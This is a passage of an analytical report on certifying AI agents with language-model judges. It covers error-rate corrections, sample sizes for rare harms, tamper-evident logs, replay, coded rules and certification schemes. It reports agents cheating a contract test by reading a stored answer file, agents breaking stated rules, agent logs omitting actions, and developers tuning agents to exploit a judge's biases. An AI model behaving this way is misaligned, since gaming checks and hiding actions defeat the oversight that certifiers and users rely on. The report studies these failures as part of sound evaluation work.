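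The certifier could instead ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels on random trajectories from the agent. The estimated unsafe rate would then have a standard deviation of about 0.70 points, half that of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when using a judge beats using human labels alone. With a 1% unsafe rate and a sensitivity of 90%, this judge would need a specificity above about 99.3% to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

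For rare harms, it is cheaper to have people read every flagged trajectory. For the second agent, they would read about 29 trajectories and confirm 9 as unsafe. This removes the false alarms, so the certifier divides the confirmed rate of 0.9% by the judge's sensitivity to get 1%. The standard deviation of that estimate falls to about 0.34 percentage points if the readers make no mistakes. The certifier still needs labelled unsafe trajectories to estimate how many the judge missed.

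### When an old calibration no longer applies

The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the share of unsafe trajectories in the reference set differs from the share in the agent's real work. It requires only that the judge have the same sensitivity and specificity on both.

Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, requires more of the labelled data, which should be a random sample of the agent's own runs. In its basic form, the method takes the flagged rate on all trajectories and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones. With the reference set, where 25% of trajectories are unsafe and the judge flags 24%, it would add 1 point and estimate 3.88% for an agent whose true rate is 1%. An improved version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get and can fall back on the human labels when the judge is poor.

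The assumption that a judge has the same error rates on two sets of material is a strong one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests it using *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the correction divides by *J*, a poor judge magnifies every calibration error. An error of 1 point in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected rate by about 1 point if *J* is 0.88, and by about 10 points if *J* is 0.1.

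Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. *J* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study's worst case, using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

A certifier who calibrates a judge on one company's refund agent and then uses it on another's takes the same risk. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with an uncertainty range. This reduces the saving, because it requires labeled outputs from every agent.

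Correcting a judge's results for its measured error rates assumes that those rates also hold for the cases being judged, which is easy to overlook. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar, and corrected the results using a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. To account for uncertainty, it resampled both the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, which a certifier could also do. But it had no labelled pairs in which both reviewers were human, and it describes the assumption that the error rates carry over to those pairs as plausible but untested.

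### A pass mark that allows for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine the correction with a guard band. Their method starts from the assumption that the agent is unsafe and certifies it only if the flagged rate is low enough to reject that assumption:

1. Set a limit on the true unsafe rate, such as 2%.
2. Use the reference set to convert it into a flagged rate. With this judge, an agent on the limit has a flagged rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.76%.
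3. Subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the judged sample and in both of the judge's error rates. For a 5% risk of certifying an agent on the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard deviations.

The margin depends heavily on the reference set. The table applies the formula to 1,000 judged trajectories.

| What the certifier knows about the judge | Pass mark | Chance that a perfectly safe agent passes | Chance that an agent with 1% unsafe runs passes |
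|---|---|---|---|
| The exact error rates | 27 | 95% | 41% |
| Estimates from 50 unsafe and 1,500 safe labels | 26 | 92% | 34% |
| Estimates from 50 unsafe and 150 safe labels | 16 | 22% | Under 1% |

With the small reference set, even an agent that never does anything unsafe would usually fail, because the judge raises 20 false alarms on average and the pass mark is 16. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for what is lost by not knowing the judge's true error rates.

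Their main example uses a failure limit of 25%, with 10,000 judged items and 100 labelled ones. Limits for agent safety are usually much lower. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when an error rate is estimated from three false alarms. A certifier with so few labels should check the result by simulation or collect more labels.

A judge's verdicts cannot establish how often an agent is unsafe without some true labels. A judge that flags 2% of trajectories might be perfect and evaluating an agent that is unsafe 2% of the time, or it might have a specificity of 98% and be evaluating a perfectly safe agent. No number of extra verdicts can distinguish the two cases. Wang (2026) proves a similar result in *The Verification Tax* for calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Without true labels, no evaluator, however capable,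 can guarantee a good estimate of that gap, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical outputs.

### How many clean trajectories a rare harm needs

For serious harms, a 2% limit is far too high. Suppose the certifier wants to show that an agent leaks a customer's bank details in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and people confirm or dismiss every flag.

If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no leak in *n* runs would be 0.999*ⁿ*. The certifier needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

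*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A certifier that finds no leaks in 2,995 trajectories can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trajectories approximates this upper limit, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trajectories. If the certifier finds a single leak, it needs about 4,740 trajectories to support the same 0.1% limit.

These figures assume that the judge catches every leak. If it catches 90%, the chance of detecting a leak in a given trajectory falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, and the certifier needs 3,328 clean trajectories. At a specificity of 98%, people would also have to review roughly 67 false alarms.

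The 90% is an estimate, based on the judge catching 45 of 50 unsafe trajectories. The judge's true sensitivity could be as low as about 80%, which would raise the number to 3,744. Combining two limits that each have 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence overall.

The usual formula for error bars fails when no leaks are observed. It multiplies 1.96 by the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the observed rate, so the result is 0% plus or minus 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data sets of 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. The calculation above uses the one-sided form of the exact method, which a certifier may reasonably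 prefer because it errs toward making an agent look less safe.

Wang's paper also proves that when the sample size multiplied by the error rate is below about 1, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. The theorem doesn't cover counts of harmful runs, but multiplying the sample size by the rate of harmful runs is still informative. An agent that leaks data in 0.1% of runs would leak once on average in 1,000 trajectories, and 37% of samples that size would contain no leak.

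### Independent and representative runs

All of these calculations assume that the trajectories are independent of one another and representative of the agent's real work.

Runs that share a scenario are not fully independent. Suppose a certifier runs 100 scenarios 30 times each and finds no leak in 3,000 runs. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the certifier has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit on the leak rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Real agents vary somewhat between runs, so the limit usually lies between those two figures. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the usual formula were too narrow for small sets of grouped questions, even with the standard adjustment for grouping. They suggest a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

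A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out part of the agent's work. Suppose a tenth of the refund agent's real work is closing accounts, and the agent leaks data in 5% of those cases, or 0.5% of all its runs. A certifier who tests only refunds could collect 2,995 clean trajectories and report a rate below 0.1%, a fifth of the true figure.

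## Records, replay and rule-based checks as evidence

The calculations so far assume that the certifier's 1,000 verdicts are the ones the judge gave, and that the 1,000 trajectories are all the agent produced. An outside auditor may want evidence of both. The auditor could ask for a record proving that the judge returned each verdict, a way to reproduce the verdict, or a way to check the agent without the judge. A company may be able to meet one of these requests but not the others. For example, its records could prove that the judge answered "safe" about a run, even if the judge was wrong and the agent had leaked a customer's bank details.

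### What to record about each verdict

The record should let someone who wasn't there work out what the judge read, what it wrote, and how a program turned that into a verdict.

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The whole trajectory, including failed tool calls | Read what the judge read, or give it to another judge |
| The pin described earlier, including the policy text, full request, model identifier and settings | Check which judge answered, under which policy, and whether a program cut off part of the trajectory |
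| The judge's raw output | Check that the program read the verdict correctly |
| The time of each request, with all retries and errors | Look for repeated attempts after an unwelcome verdict |
| A hash of each item | Detect later changes |

A monitor's name can appear in a log even if the monitor didn't read everything. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an identified monitor scored every risky tool call. In one invented test log, the monitor scored one of three risky steps and missed a money transfer and a deleted record. A certifier who relies on a runtime monitor's log needs a check like this.

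### What a tamper-evident log proves

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, explains the usual method, a hash chain. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which the program calculates from the sequence number, the previous hash and the row's contents.

If someone changes verdict 412 from "unsafe" to "safe", the hash of row 412 no longer matches the row's contents. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 413, so they have to recalculate every later row too. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. The outsider's copy would not match a rewritten log.

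Methods for sealing records are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps and uses them to seal the record of a whole agent session with a signature and a trusted timestamp.

The system in *aiAuthZ* can also erase old private data without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover a fingerprint of the data rather than the data itself. A refund company may need this to protect its customers. But once the company has erased a trajectory, an auditor can confirm only that the judge gave a verdict on it, and can't rerun the judge on it.

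A matching hash shows that a record existed and hasn't changed since it was hashed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a match doesn't by itself show who wrote the record or whether its contents are true. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

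Yue Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which experimenters put 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can't establish that the agent always followed a rule. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both. If that conclusion is "the agent always had approval", it is wrong in the second case. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only the recorded entries.

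Checking an agent's log for omissions requires a second record that the agent and its operators can't alter. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" because a person might have sent it from the same account. A single proven violation disproves a claim that the agent always follows a rule, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action.

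For the refund agent, the payment provider's statement could serve as the second record. If it lists 1,012 refunds and the developer supplied 1,000 trajectories, the developer would need to explain the extra 12. Similarly, a bill from the model provider for 3,000 requests would suggest that the developer ran the judge on the full set three times, perhaps to report the best total.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement applies to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028, but Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

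### What a replay needs

Replaying an agent is much harder than rerunning a judge on a stored trajectory. To replay the refund agent, someone would have to restore the customer database to its earlier state and provide a payment system that doesn't send the money twice.

Solozobov lists six things needed to rerun a decision under changed conditions, for example with a different policy:

- the exact model version
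- everything the model had in front of it, including the descriptions of its tools
- the seed or sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output may vary
- a description of what the monitor could see
- the permissions and policy in force
- a way to recreate the environment and the effects of the tools

Solozobov then scored four existing records with a program that checks for twelve kinds of evidence. It gives 1 point for each kind that is present and half a point for each that is partly present. The average scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and none of the records met the conditions for replay.

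This result doesn't show how common the problem is. One of the four records was synthetic, and the two public ones weren't meant as audit evidence. The program checks only some of the six conditions and never gives more than half a point for the field on policy and replay notes, and nobody attempted a replay. The list of conditions is more useful to a certifier than the scores. Two of the records got exactly the same score, but one didn't identify who or what had scored it, and the other had an inadequate record of messages and tool calls. An auditor should therefore ask what is missing from a record instead of asking for its score.

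### How many replays should match

Even with a complete record, rerunning an unchanged judge won't always reproduce its original verdicts. In the invented example, an auditor who reruns 50 random trajectories has about a 40% chance of finding at least one changed verdict. If the auditor reruns all 1,000, about 10 verdicts will change on average, usually between 6 and 14. Forty changes would suggest that the judge had changed or that someone had altered the record. With deterministic serving, even one change would need an explanation.

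Detecting a change in the judge's behaviour on a single trajectory takes many more replays. Xu (2026) proves in *The Oversight Gap* that distinguishing two random sources of responses takes on the order of 1/*e*² replays from each, where *e* is the distance between them. For a two-way verdict, that distance is the difference between the two sources' chances of returning "unsafe".

Suppose an auditor suspects that an update has raised the chance of an "unsafe" verdict on one trajectory from 50% to 60%. Then *e* is 0.1, and 1/*e*² is 100. Over 100 runs, the share of "unsafe" verdicts has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point change is hard to distinguish from chance. Xu's result shows how the number of runs needed grows but omits a constant factor. A standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change would need nearly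 400 runs both before and after the update. Detecting a 1-point change would take about 100 times as many runs.

If a deterministic judge's answer has changed, one run before the update and one after are enough to show it. If the judge is random, no number of replays can prove a change, because either version could have produced any sequence of verdicts. An auditor can run each trajectory fewer times by pooling the results across trajectories. If the update affected all 20 close-call trajectories equally, 20 runs on each would provide 400 verdicts.

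### Repeatable agents that are wrong

A successful replay also doesn't show that the original decision was right. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested this on agents that review suspicious transactions, check trades against portfolio limits and handle errors in financial data. The tests used 4,705 runs at temperature 0, with 50 cases for each task. The table gives results for four of the models on suspicious transactions.

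| Agent's model | Cases with the same decision in every run | Cases with the same tool calls in every run | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |

Qwen was perfectly repeatable partly because it chose "investigate" in 76% of cases. The Claude models often reached the same decision through different tool calls, so an auditor has to specify whether a replay must reproduce the decision or the whole trajectory.

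The study found no detectable relationship between determinism and accuracy. Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31, which is wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction. Two of the combinations had only two cases each, and all the models are old.

Khatchadourian also proposes a faithfulness test, which checks whether the evidence the agent retrieved supports the reasons it gave. The test uses ordinary code to compare words, names and numbers, because a language model judge would add its own variation. It agreed with people on 89 of 100 samples, but Khatchadourian didn't apply it to the study's 4,705 runs because checking it with human labels would have cost too much.

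Khatchadourian argues that accuracy figures can't be trusted for compliance until an agent is highly deterministic, and suggests small, repeatable models for work that auditors must replay. That requirement is too strict, because the correction for false alarms and misses described earlier also works for a judge whose verdicts vary. An institution that needs to know why it flagged one customer needs the individual decision, but it can keep the original record instead of replaying the decision.

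### What code can check

Shergadwala's advice to leave counting to ordinary code also applies to many rules for agents, such as spending limits.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written requirements for three kinds of agent: customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a value with a database or asking the user to confirm.

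The table applies this approach to the refund agent.

| Requirement | What code compares | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use only permitted tools | Each tool's name with a fixed list | Whether the agent had a good reason to use a permitted tool |
| Refund no more than the customer paid, and get approval above $50 | The amount with the order record and the approval log | Whether the customer's reason is believable |
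| Send customer data only to that customer | The recipient with the address on the order | Whether the message reveals something about another customer |
| Confirm the customer's identity before opening a file | The order of the tool calls | Whether strange answers should have made the agent suspicious |

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code couldn't enforce: tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, a customer service agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, but users can ask in many ways. A developer could write code that blocks compensation until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation", but that is a different rule and would frustrate many users.

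The 74% figure applies only to agents with specific written rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. They also had language models write the requirements for the medical agent, and those requirements may not match what a hospital would ask for.

The same code can check stored trajectories or block an action before it happens. When Hong and colleagues gave agents the enforceable rules only as instructions, the agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Blocking removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without it.

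Blocking can also support a stronger claim than the roughly 3,000 clean trajectories described earlier, which would only show a leak rate below 0.1%. If every email passes through a gateway that rejects unlisted addresses, the agent can't email data to an unlisted address. The auditor then has to check the gateway and confirm that the agent has no other way to send data.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

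One objection is that rules catch only the harms their writers thought of. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated support desk. The experiment added one fault to each copy of a correct run, then compared eight coded rules with a 14-billion-parameter judge instructed to check every step.

| Fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
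| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Invented product code | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Stopping too early | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Looking up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Neither the rules nor the judge raised a false alarm on 100 clean runs. The objection is correct about rules, which missed two kinds of fault entirely. But the judge also missed most of the invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

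Stricter rules can catch more, but they also raise more false alarms. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools, which caught all 50 runs that had skipped the policy. But when a language model, rather than a script, operated the support desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

Some rules can catch harms their authors didn't foresee. A list of permitted email addresses blocks every other address, including ones that nobody thought to forbid. A certifier could also plant a fake customer file that the agent doesn't need for any refund. If the agent opens it, code can flag the run regardless of the agent's reason.

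Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar but accidental trap. Agents scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test by reading a stored file that contained the answers. One test case wrongly expected them to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do, so the perfect score exposed the cheating. Without access to the file, they scored 68%.

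Wahi mainly discusses systems in which one model rewrites an agent's instructions and another judges the changes. Wahi recommends letting a coded check reject any change, with no way for the judge to overrule it. Over about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate after the judge approved them, in one case from 89% to 33%.

These 13 cases give only limited support for coded rules. The pass rates depended partly on language model judges. Two rejections happened because the model's instructions allowed more examples than the check did. One of the 13 was a broken prompt that, according to another part of the paper, only a human audit caught. The test suites were small, with 9 to 100 cases, and Wahi used a single model family and reported pass rates from single runs. Wahi's rule still makes sense for requirements that code can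 check exactly. For example, when code checks the amount of a $500 refund, a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

### Combining rules, repeated judging and human review

A certifier could combine these methods in the invented example as follows:

1. **Run the coded checks on all 1,000 trajectories.** Compare the trajectories with the payment provider's records too. If a check fails, only a person can dismiss the failure, and must give a written reason.
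2. **Run the judge five times on every trajectory and save all 5,000 verdicts.** The judge flags 10 trajectories every time and, on average, gives split verdicts on about 19 of the 20 close-call items.
3. **Have people read those 29 trajectories.** Two people should label each split one independently, as described earlier.
4. **Have people read a random sample of the trajectories that the judge passed every time.** This is the only step that looks for harms that both the rules and the judge consistently miss.

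Skipping the random sample would save money, but reviewers could miss failures that the judge misses on every run. When Mohammadi ran the judge three times on each trajectory and took the majority, it missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. On 32 of those, none of the three runs raised a flag, so reviewers who read only the trajectories on which the runs disagreed would never have seen them.

The sample also has to be fairly large. Khatchadourian suggests human review of 5% of trajectories for the most repeatable agents, which here would be about 49 of the roughly 970 that the judge always passes. Even if all 49 were safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the number of unsafe trajectories among the 970 would be more than 50, well above the pass mark of 20. Reading 300 and finding no harm would reduce that limit to about 8. With the 29 from step 3, people would read about a third of all the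 trajectories.

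## What certification schemes require of automated judges

How much of this work a certifier has to do depends on whether the certificate covers an organisation's procedures, a product or the result of one test. In the invented example, the refund company could hold a certificate for how it tests agents, another for the refund agent itself, and a laboratory report showing that one judge flagged 19 of 1,000 trajectories. A buyer might take any of these as a promise that the agent is safe, but only the laboratory report would have to include the judge's count.

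### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying how an agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) explains the process and reproduces the standard's requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. Each certificate covers an identified agent system. External auditors assess the developer's controls, AIUC tests the agent, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results.

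The standard requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented information, unauthorised tool calls and other risks specific to the product. The developer should keep records of each test's scope, its results and any fixes.

The published requirements and controls don't specify whether a person, a coded rule or a language model should grade the outputs of these tests. They also don't mention reruns or a judge's version or error rates, and they set no pass mark. AIUC keeps a more detailed list of acceptable evidence in an online registry, so auditors may apply stricter rules.

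The missing grading rules matter because there are so many tests. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. If a judge with 98% specificity graded that many tests of a flawless agent, it would raise about 117 false alarms. A buyer therefore learns little from the number of tests without knowing how they were graded.

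AIUC-1 also covers runtime monitors, as part of the product. Under the scheme, developers should detect adversarial inputs and review their detection rules every quarter. Measuring an input filter's false positives and false negatives is optional (developers "may" do it), as is keeping tamper-evident logs.

The developer must test the agent internally before releasing any change that needs formal approval. The standard doesn't require a new outside test then, so a new version could run for up to three months before outside testers see it. Developers decide which changes need approval, and the standard suggests including new models, material changes to the prompt, added or removed guardrails, and anything that raises or lowers performance on evaluations by 10%.

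In the invented example, the meaning of that 10% depends on how "performance" is defined. If it is the number of flags, 10% of 20 is 2 flags, and a rerun on the same trajectories would change the total by at least 2 about 64% of the time. If it is the share of runs judged safe, a 10% drop from 98% would require about 98 extra flags.

Critics have paid more attention to AIUC's independence than to its grading. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The developer chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser also notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2026),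 the American accountants' body AICPA partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification in October 2026. This may give the scheme some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI. An auditor checks whether the refund company has sensible procedures for testing agents and follows them, but the auditor doesn't decide whether 20 flags in 1,000 runs is too many. The company chooses its own test methods, so rules about judge versions, reruns or error rates apply only if the company writes them into its procedures.

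Outside bodies supervise ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers more closely than they supervise AIUC-1 auditors. ISO (2025) has published a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that certify AI management systems, and national accreditation bodies assess these organisations. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists accreditations from three such bodies for ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1, BSI audits only the operational controls. Schellman describes itself as accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 but "authorized" for AIUC-1.

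According to *Maintaining Compliance*, an online lesson about the standard, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits roughly one and two years after certification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model, was available for only about 14 months, so a company using such a model as its judge could go through two judges before its certificate expires.

### The EU rules

Model developers voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but it is not a certification scheme. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, so the refund company's certifier wouldn't use it directly.

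However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real-world conditions.

How hard a reproducibility requirement is for a judge to meet depends on which result must be reproducible. In the invented example, two runs give the same individual verdict 99% of the time, and their total flag counts usually differ by only a few. But the two runs produce the same overall pass-or-fail result for the agent only about 52% of the time. A developer could therefore call the same judge reproducible or unreproducible, depending on which measure the developer reports.

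The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it sets in advance, and keep dated, signed test reports. The Act has no specific rules for language model judges, so it doesn't require a provider to rerun a judge or report its version. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

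A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Replacing a runtime monitor built into the product might count as such a modification, but replacing a judge that only graded the tests wouldn't, because the system stays the same even if the new judge would have failed it.

### Official testing guidance

The most detailed official advice on judges is the July 2026 guidance from the network behind the joint testing exercises, whose ten members include the United States, the EU and Singapore. The guidance is voluntary and written for third-party evaluators. The table compares it with AIUC-1's requirements and controls.

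| Question | International network's guidance | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What should grade the outputs? | Weigh language model judges against coded rules | Not specified |
| How should evaluators check a judge? | Compare it with human judgements on a representative sample | Not specified |
| How many times should they run each test? | Several, depending on the budget | Not specified |
| Should results include uncertainty? | Yes, such as a confidence interval | Not specified |
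| What should they record? | Full logs of the test and the judge, model version, provider, code version and scoring settings | Scope, results and fixes |
| Does it cover tests of agents? | No, although many of the practices apply | Yes |

The standard for agents has no published rules for automated judges, and the guidance that explains how to use them does not cover agents. The International Network also excludes adversarial testing, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, all of which a certifier needs.

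The guidance recommends running each test item several times, but doesn't separately recommend rerunning the judge on a saved answer. Repeating the whole test mixes variation in the judge with variation in the model under test. The guidance also notes that batching can make outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, and recommends recording who served the model.

The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another. The same applies to a judge's prompt. For help choosing between judges and coded rules, the network refers evaluators to Singapore's starter kit for testing applications.

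The network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST took comments on it until March 31, 2026, and the network's July guidance still cited the initial version. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to show how statistical models can separate the sources of variation in test scores. A certifier could use the same approach to separate the variation between a judge's repeated runs from differences between trajectories.

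ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft from August, which helps organisations design their own assessments, including assessments of agents. All these documents are voluntary, and none leads to a certificate.

### The American auditor commitments

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire outside auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3.

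The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that by December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

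Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that as of December 6 the pledges were still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments Stan lists covers how auditors should test a model or grade the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

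An auditor could meet these commitments in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work, for example by replicating its tests, from assessments that apply independent methods. An auditor who replicates the tests will have to explain any verdicts that change on a rerun, while one who uses a different judge will have to explain why its verdicts differ from those of the developer's judge.

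### Letting only rules and people decide

Some researchers would not let a language model's verdict decide an important question. Wahi comes close to this view, recommending that coded checks have a veto that no judge can overrule. RAND finds that existing judges suffer from bias, low robustness and disagreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

AIUC wants financial institutions to rely on records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences, and to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as an unverified explanation. AIUC was referring to the agent's reasoning, but a judge's written reasons are the same kind of text, and Shergadwala found that a judge's reasons can change while its verdict stays the same.

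This approach works well even when the judge changes, if people read every trajectory or a random sample. It works less well if a judge selects which trajectories they read, because a new judge that misses more harms would also lower the number of harms that people confirm.

The approach takes a lot of work when the agent keeps changing. Coded rules still work on a new version, except for any new tools, but people have to read a new set of trajectories. Testing four times a year with 1,000 trajectories each time would require 4,000 readings, or about 667 hours at ten minutes each.

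In return, the certifier is much more likely to pass an acceptable agent. Suppose people read all 1,000 trajectories without mistakes, and the certifier accepts a 5% risk of passing an agent that is unsafe in exactly 2% of its runs. An agent then passes if it has at most 12 confirmed unsafe runs, and one with a true unsafe rate of 1% passes about 79% of the time. With Feng and colleagues' method and a judge with known error rates, the same agent passed 41% of the time. Real readers make mistakes and disagree with each other, so 79% is a best case.

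### Treating the judge as a calibrated instrument

Accredited laboratories routinely use imperfect instruments and report the size of their errors. Feng et al. and Lee et al. have worked out how to do this for automated judges, and UKAS already accepts a similar approach for human examiners who classify samples. The international network's guidance is also broadly in line with this approach, since it suggests using prediction-powered inference to improve a judge's results.

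The comparison with laboratory instruments is weaker when the agent changes. A balance calibrated with one company's weights works equally well on another's, but Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. A new agent version may write differently or use new tools, so the certifier has to check that the old error rates still apply.

When only the judge changes, the labels in the reference set are still correct, so the certifier can recalibrate by running the new judge on the same trajectories. With the larger reference set described earlier, this takes 1,550 judging requests per run and no new human reading.

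When the agent changes, the certifier may need new labels. Labelling 1,550 new trajectories every quarter would take 6,200 readings a year, compared with 4,000 for reading every test trajectory without the judge. Calibration saves work only if one reference set is used for several tests, or if the judge scores far more than 1,550 trajectories per test. A certifier could start with a smaller fresh sample and relabel in full only if the error rates seem to have changed.

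Calibration also has to use the right measure. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with human labels makes a judge look better than it is. A scheme that required only "validation against human judgement" could accept a judge that never flags anything, so schemes should require sensitivity and specificity, which would rule that judge out.

A developer may also adapt the agent to a known judge by rewriting the agent's prompt until the judge stops raising flags. Some of these changes may make the agent safer, but others may only exploit the judge's biases, such as the preference for apologies reported in *Safer or Luckier?*. Keeping the certifier's judge and reference set secret would reduce this risk, but the developer then couldn't reproduce the result.

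### Certifying procedures and monitoring

Another answer is to certify that the company tests, monitors and responds properly, instead of certifying the agent's behaviour. ISO/IEC 42001 works this way, and the American commitments resemble it. The certificate can remain valid when the company introduces a new agent or judge, as long as it follows its procedures for doing so.

Monitoring can detect a change in the agent much sooner than a quarterly test. If the agent's unsafe rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the judge from the earlier calculations, used as a monitor, would flag 3.76% of runs instead of 2.88%. A standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm risk would have an 80% chance of detecting this rise after about 2,450 runs, which a busy refund agent might complete in a few days.

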